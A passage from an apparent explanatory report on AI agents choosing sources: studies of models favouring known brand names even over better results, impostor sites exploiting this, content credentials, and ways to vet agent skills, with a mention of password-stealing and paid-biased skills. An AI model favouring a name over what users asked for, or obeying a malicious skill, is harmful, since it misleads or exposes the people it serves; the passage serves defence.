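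A separate AI model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing the source. The researchers rearranged each list so that every result appeared once in every position. They compared results that met the same requirements to find which sources each model preferred. For example, all twelve models preferred Walmart, and ten preferred Booking.com.

Next they compared pairs in which one result met all the requirements the other did, plus one more. For example, if a traveller wants a pool, parking and breakfast, one hotel offers all three and the other offers only a pool and parking. The table gives the median share of cases in which the agent chose the worse result, counting only those in which it chose exactly one.

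| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | Worse result chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

The name may not explain the whole gap, because the results could have differed in ways the requirements did not capture, such as the quality of the photos or descriptions. Song and colleagues therefore put different source names on the same text. In all three kinds of search, every model chose an item more often when it carried a preferred source's name.

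The preference weakened when the researchers supplied information missing from the results, or told the model not to fill such gaps with assumptions about the source. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, found that general instructions to ignore sources had little effect. An agent's developer could try both remedies but would have to test them on the chosen model.

An agent that can't check a medical claim has good reason to prefer a respected journal to an anonymous page, but impostors can exploit this preference. Khan and colleagues found that models often treat a source's name and its web address alike when the two look similar, and they warn that attackers could invent convincing imitations. The agent's software can reduce this risk by identifying the source from the domain it actually contacted and checking that domain against a stored list of genuine ones.

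### What content credentials record

A picture or video may end up on websites other than the one that first published it. *Content credentials* are signed records of a file's origin, attached to the file itself. The technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies.

Suppose the Harbour Hotel photographs its pool with a camera that supports the standard. The camera adds a signed record that can include the device, the time and a fingerprint of the image. If someone brightens the picture in a compatible editing program, the program adds a signed entry for that change. An image generator can record that a picture came from AI. The traveller's agent can then check the signatures and confirm that the image still matches its fingerprint.

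A picture with a valid record can still mislead. The hotel could have photographed a different hotel's pool, or its own pool before the pool closed. It could also have photographed a printed picture, in which case the camera would correctly record a new photograph. The agent also has to decide whether to trust the signer, as a browser does with certificate authorities.

Missing credentials prove very little, because many cameras do not create them and websites often remove them when they resize or convert an image. An agent that rejected every image without credentials would reject many genuine ones.

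### Ways to vet a source

Each of these methods catches a different kind of failure.

| Method | What it can catch | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Known malware and suspicious instructions in a file | Content the publisher supplies later, or files too large to scan |
| Publisher verification | Impostors and altered files | A dishonest publisher, or a thief with the publisher's token |
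| Reputation | Sources that have harmed or disappointed earlier users | New sources, fake reviews and sudden changes |
| Independent testing | Poor or biased results, even without malware | Untested situations and later versions |
| Limits on the tool | Actions outside the permitted task, whatever their cause | Bad advice or misuse of access the task requires |

Suppose a traveller wants a skill that summarises hotel reviews. Her agent could give the skill access to only one review site. A skill designed to steal passwords would then fail even if every scanner had passed it. But a skill whose publisher took money from hotels could still write flattering summaries. A tester could catch this by comparing the summaries with the reviews.

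Reputation would help her less. Nearly 78% of ClawHub's skills had no stars or comments in June, according to Xiong and Zhang. LiteLLM had an established reputation and 15 to 20 million installations a week, which made the attack more damaging. The usefulness of independent tests depends on which publishers choose to take them. A paid badge can attract the worst publishers (adverse selection), as TRUSTe's seal apparently did.

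Limits are the only method in the table that works when nobody has noticed a problem with the tool. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw for OpenClaw*, an early preview, lets owners run OpenClaw agents under policies that restrict what the agents do and how they handle data, but somebody still has to decide what each skill needs. Xiong and Zhang found signs of running commands in 58% of the skills they could read and of network access in 57%, so banning either would probably disable many legitimate skills.

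Limits also protect less when the task itself is sensitive. A skill that pays hotel bills must be able to spend money. The traveller could require a verified publisher and an independently tested version, then have her bank cap the payments and allow them only to hotels she has approved.
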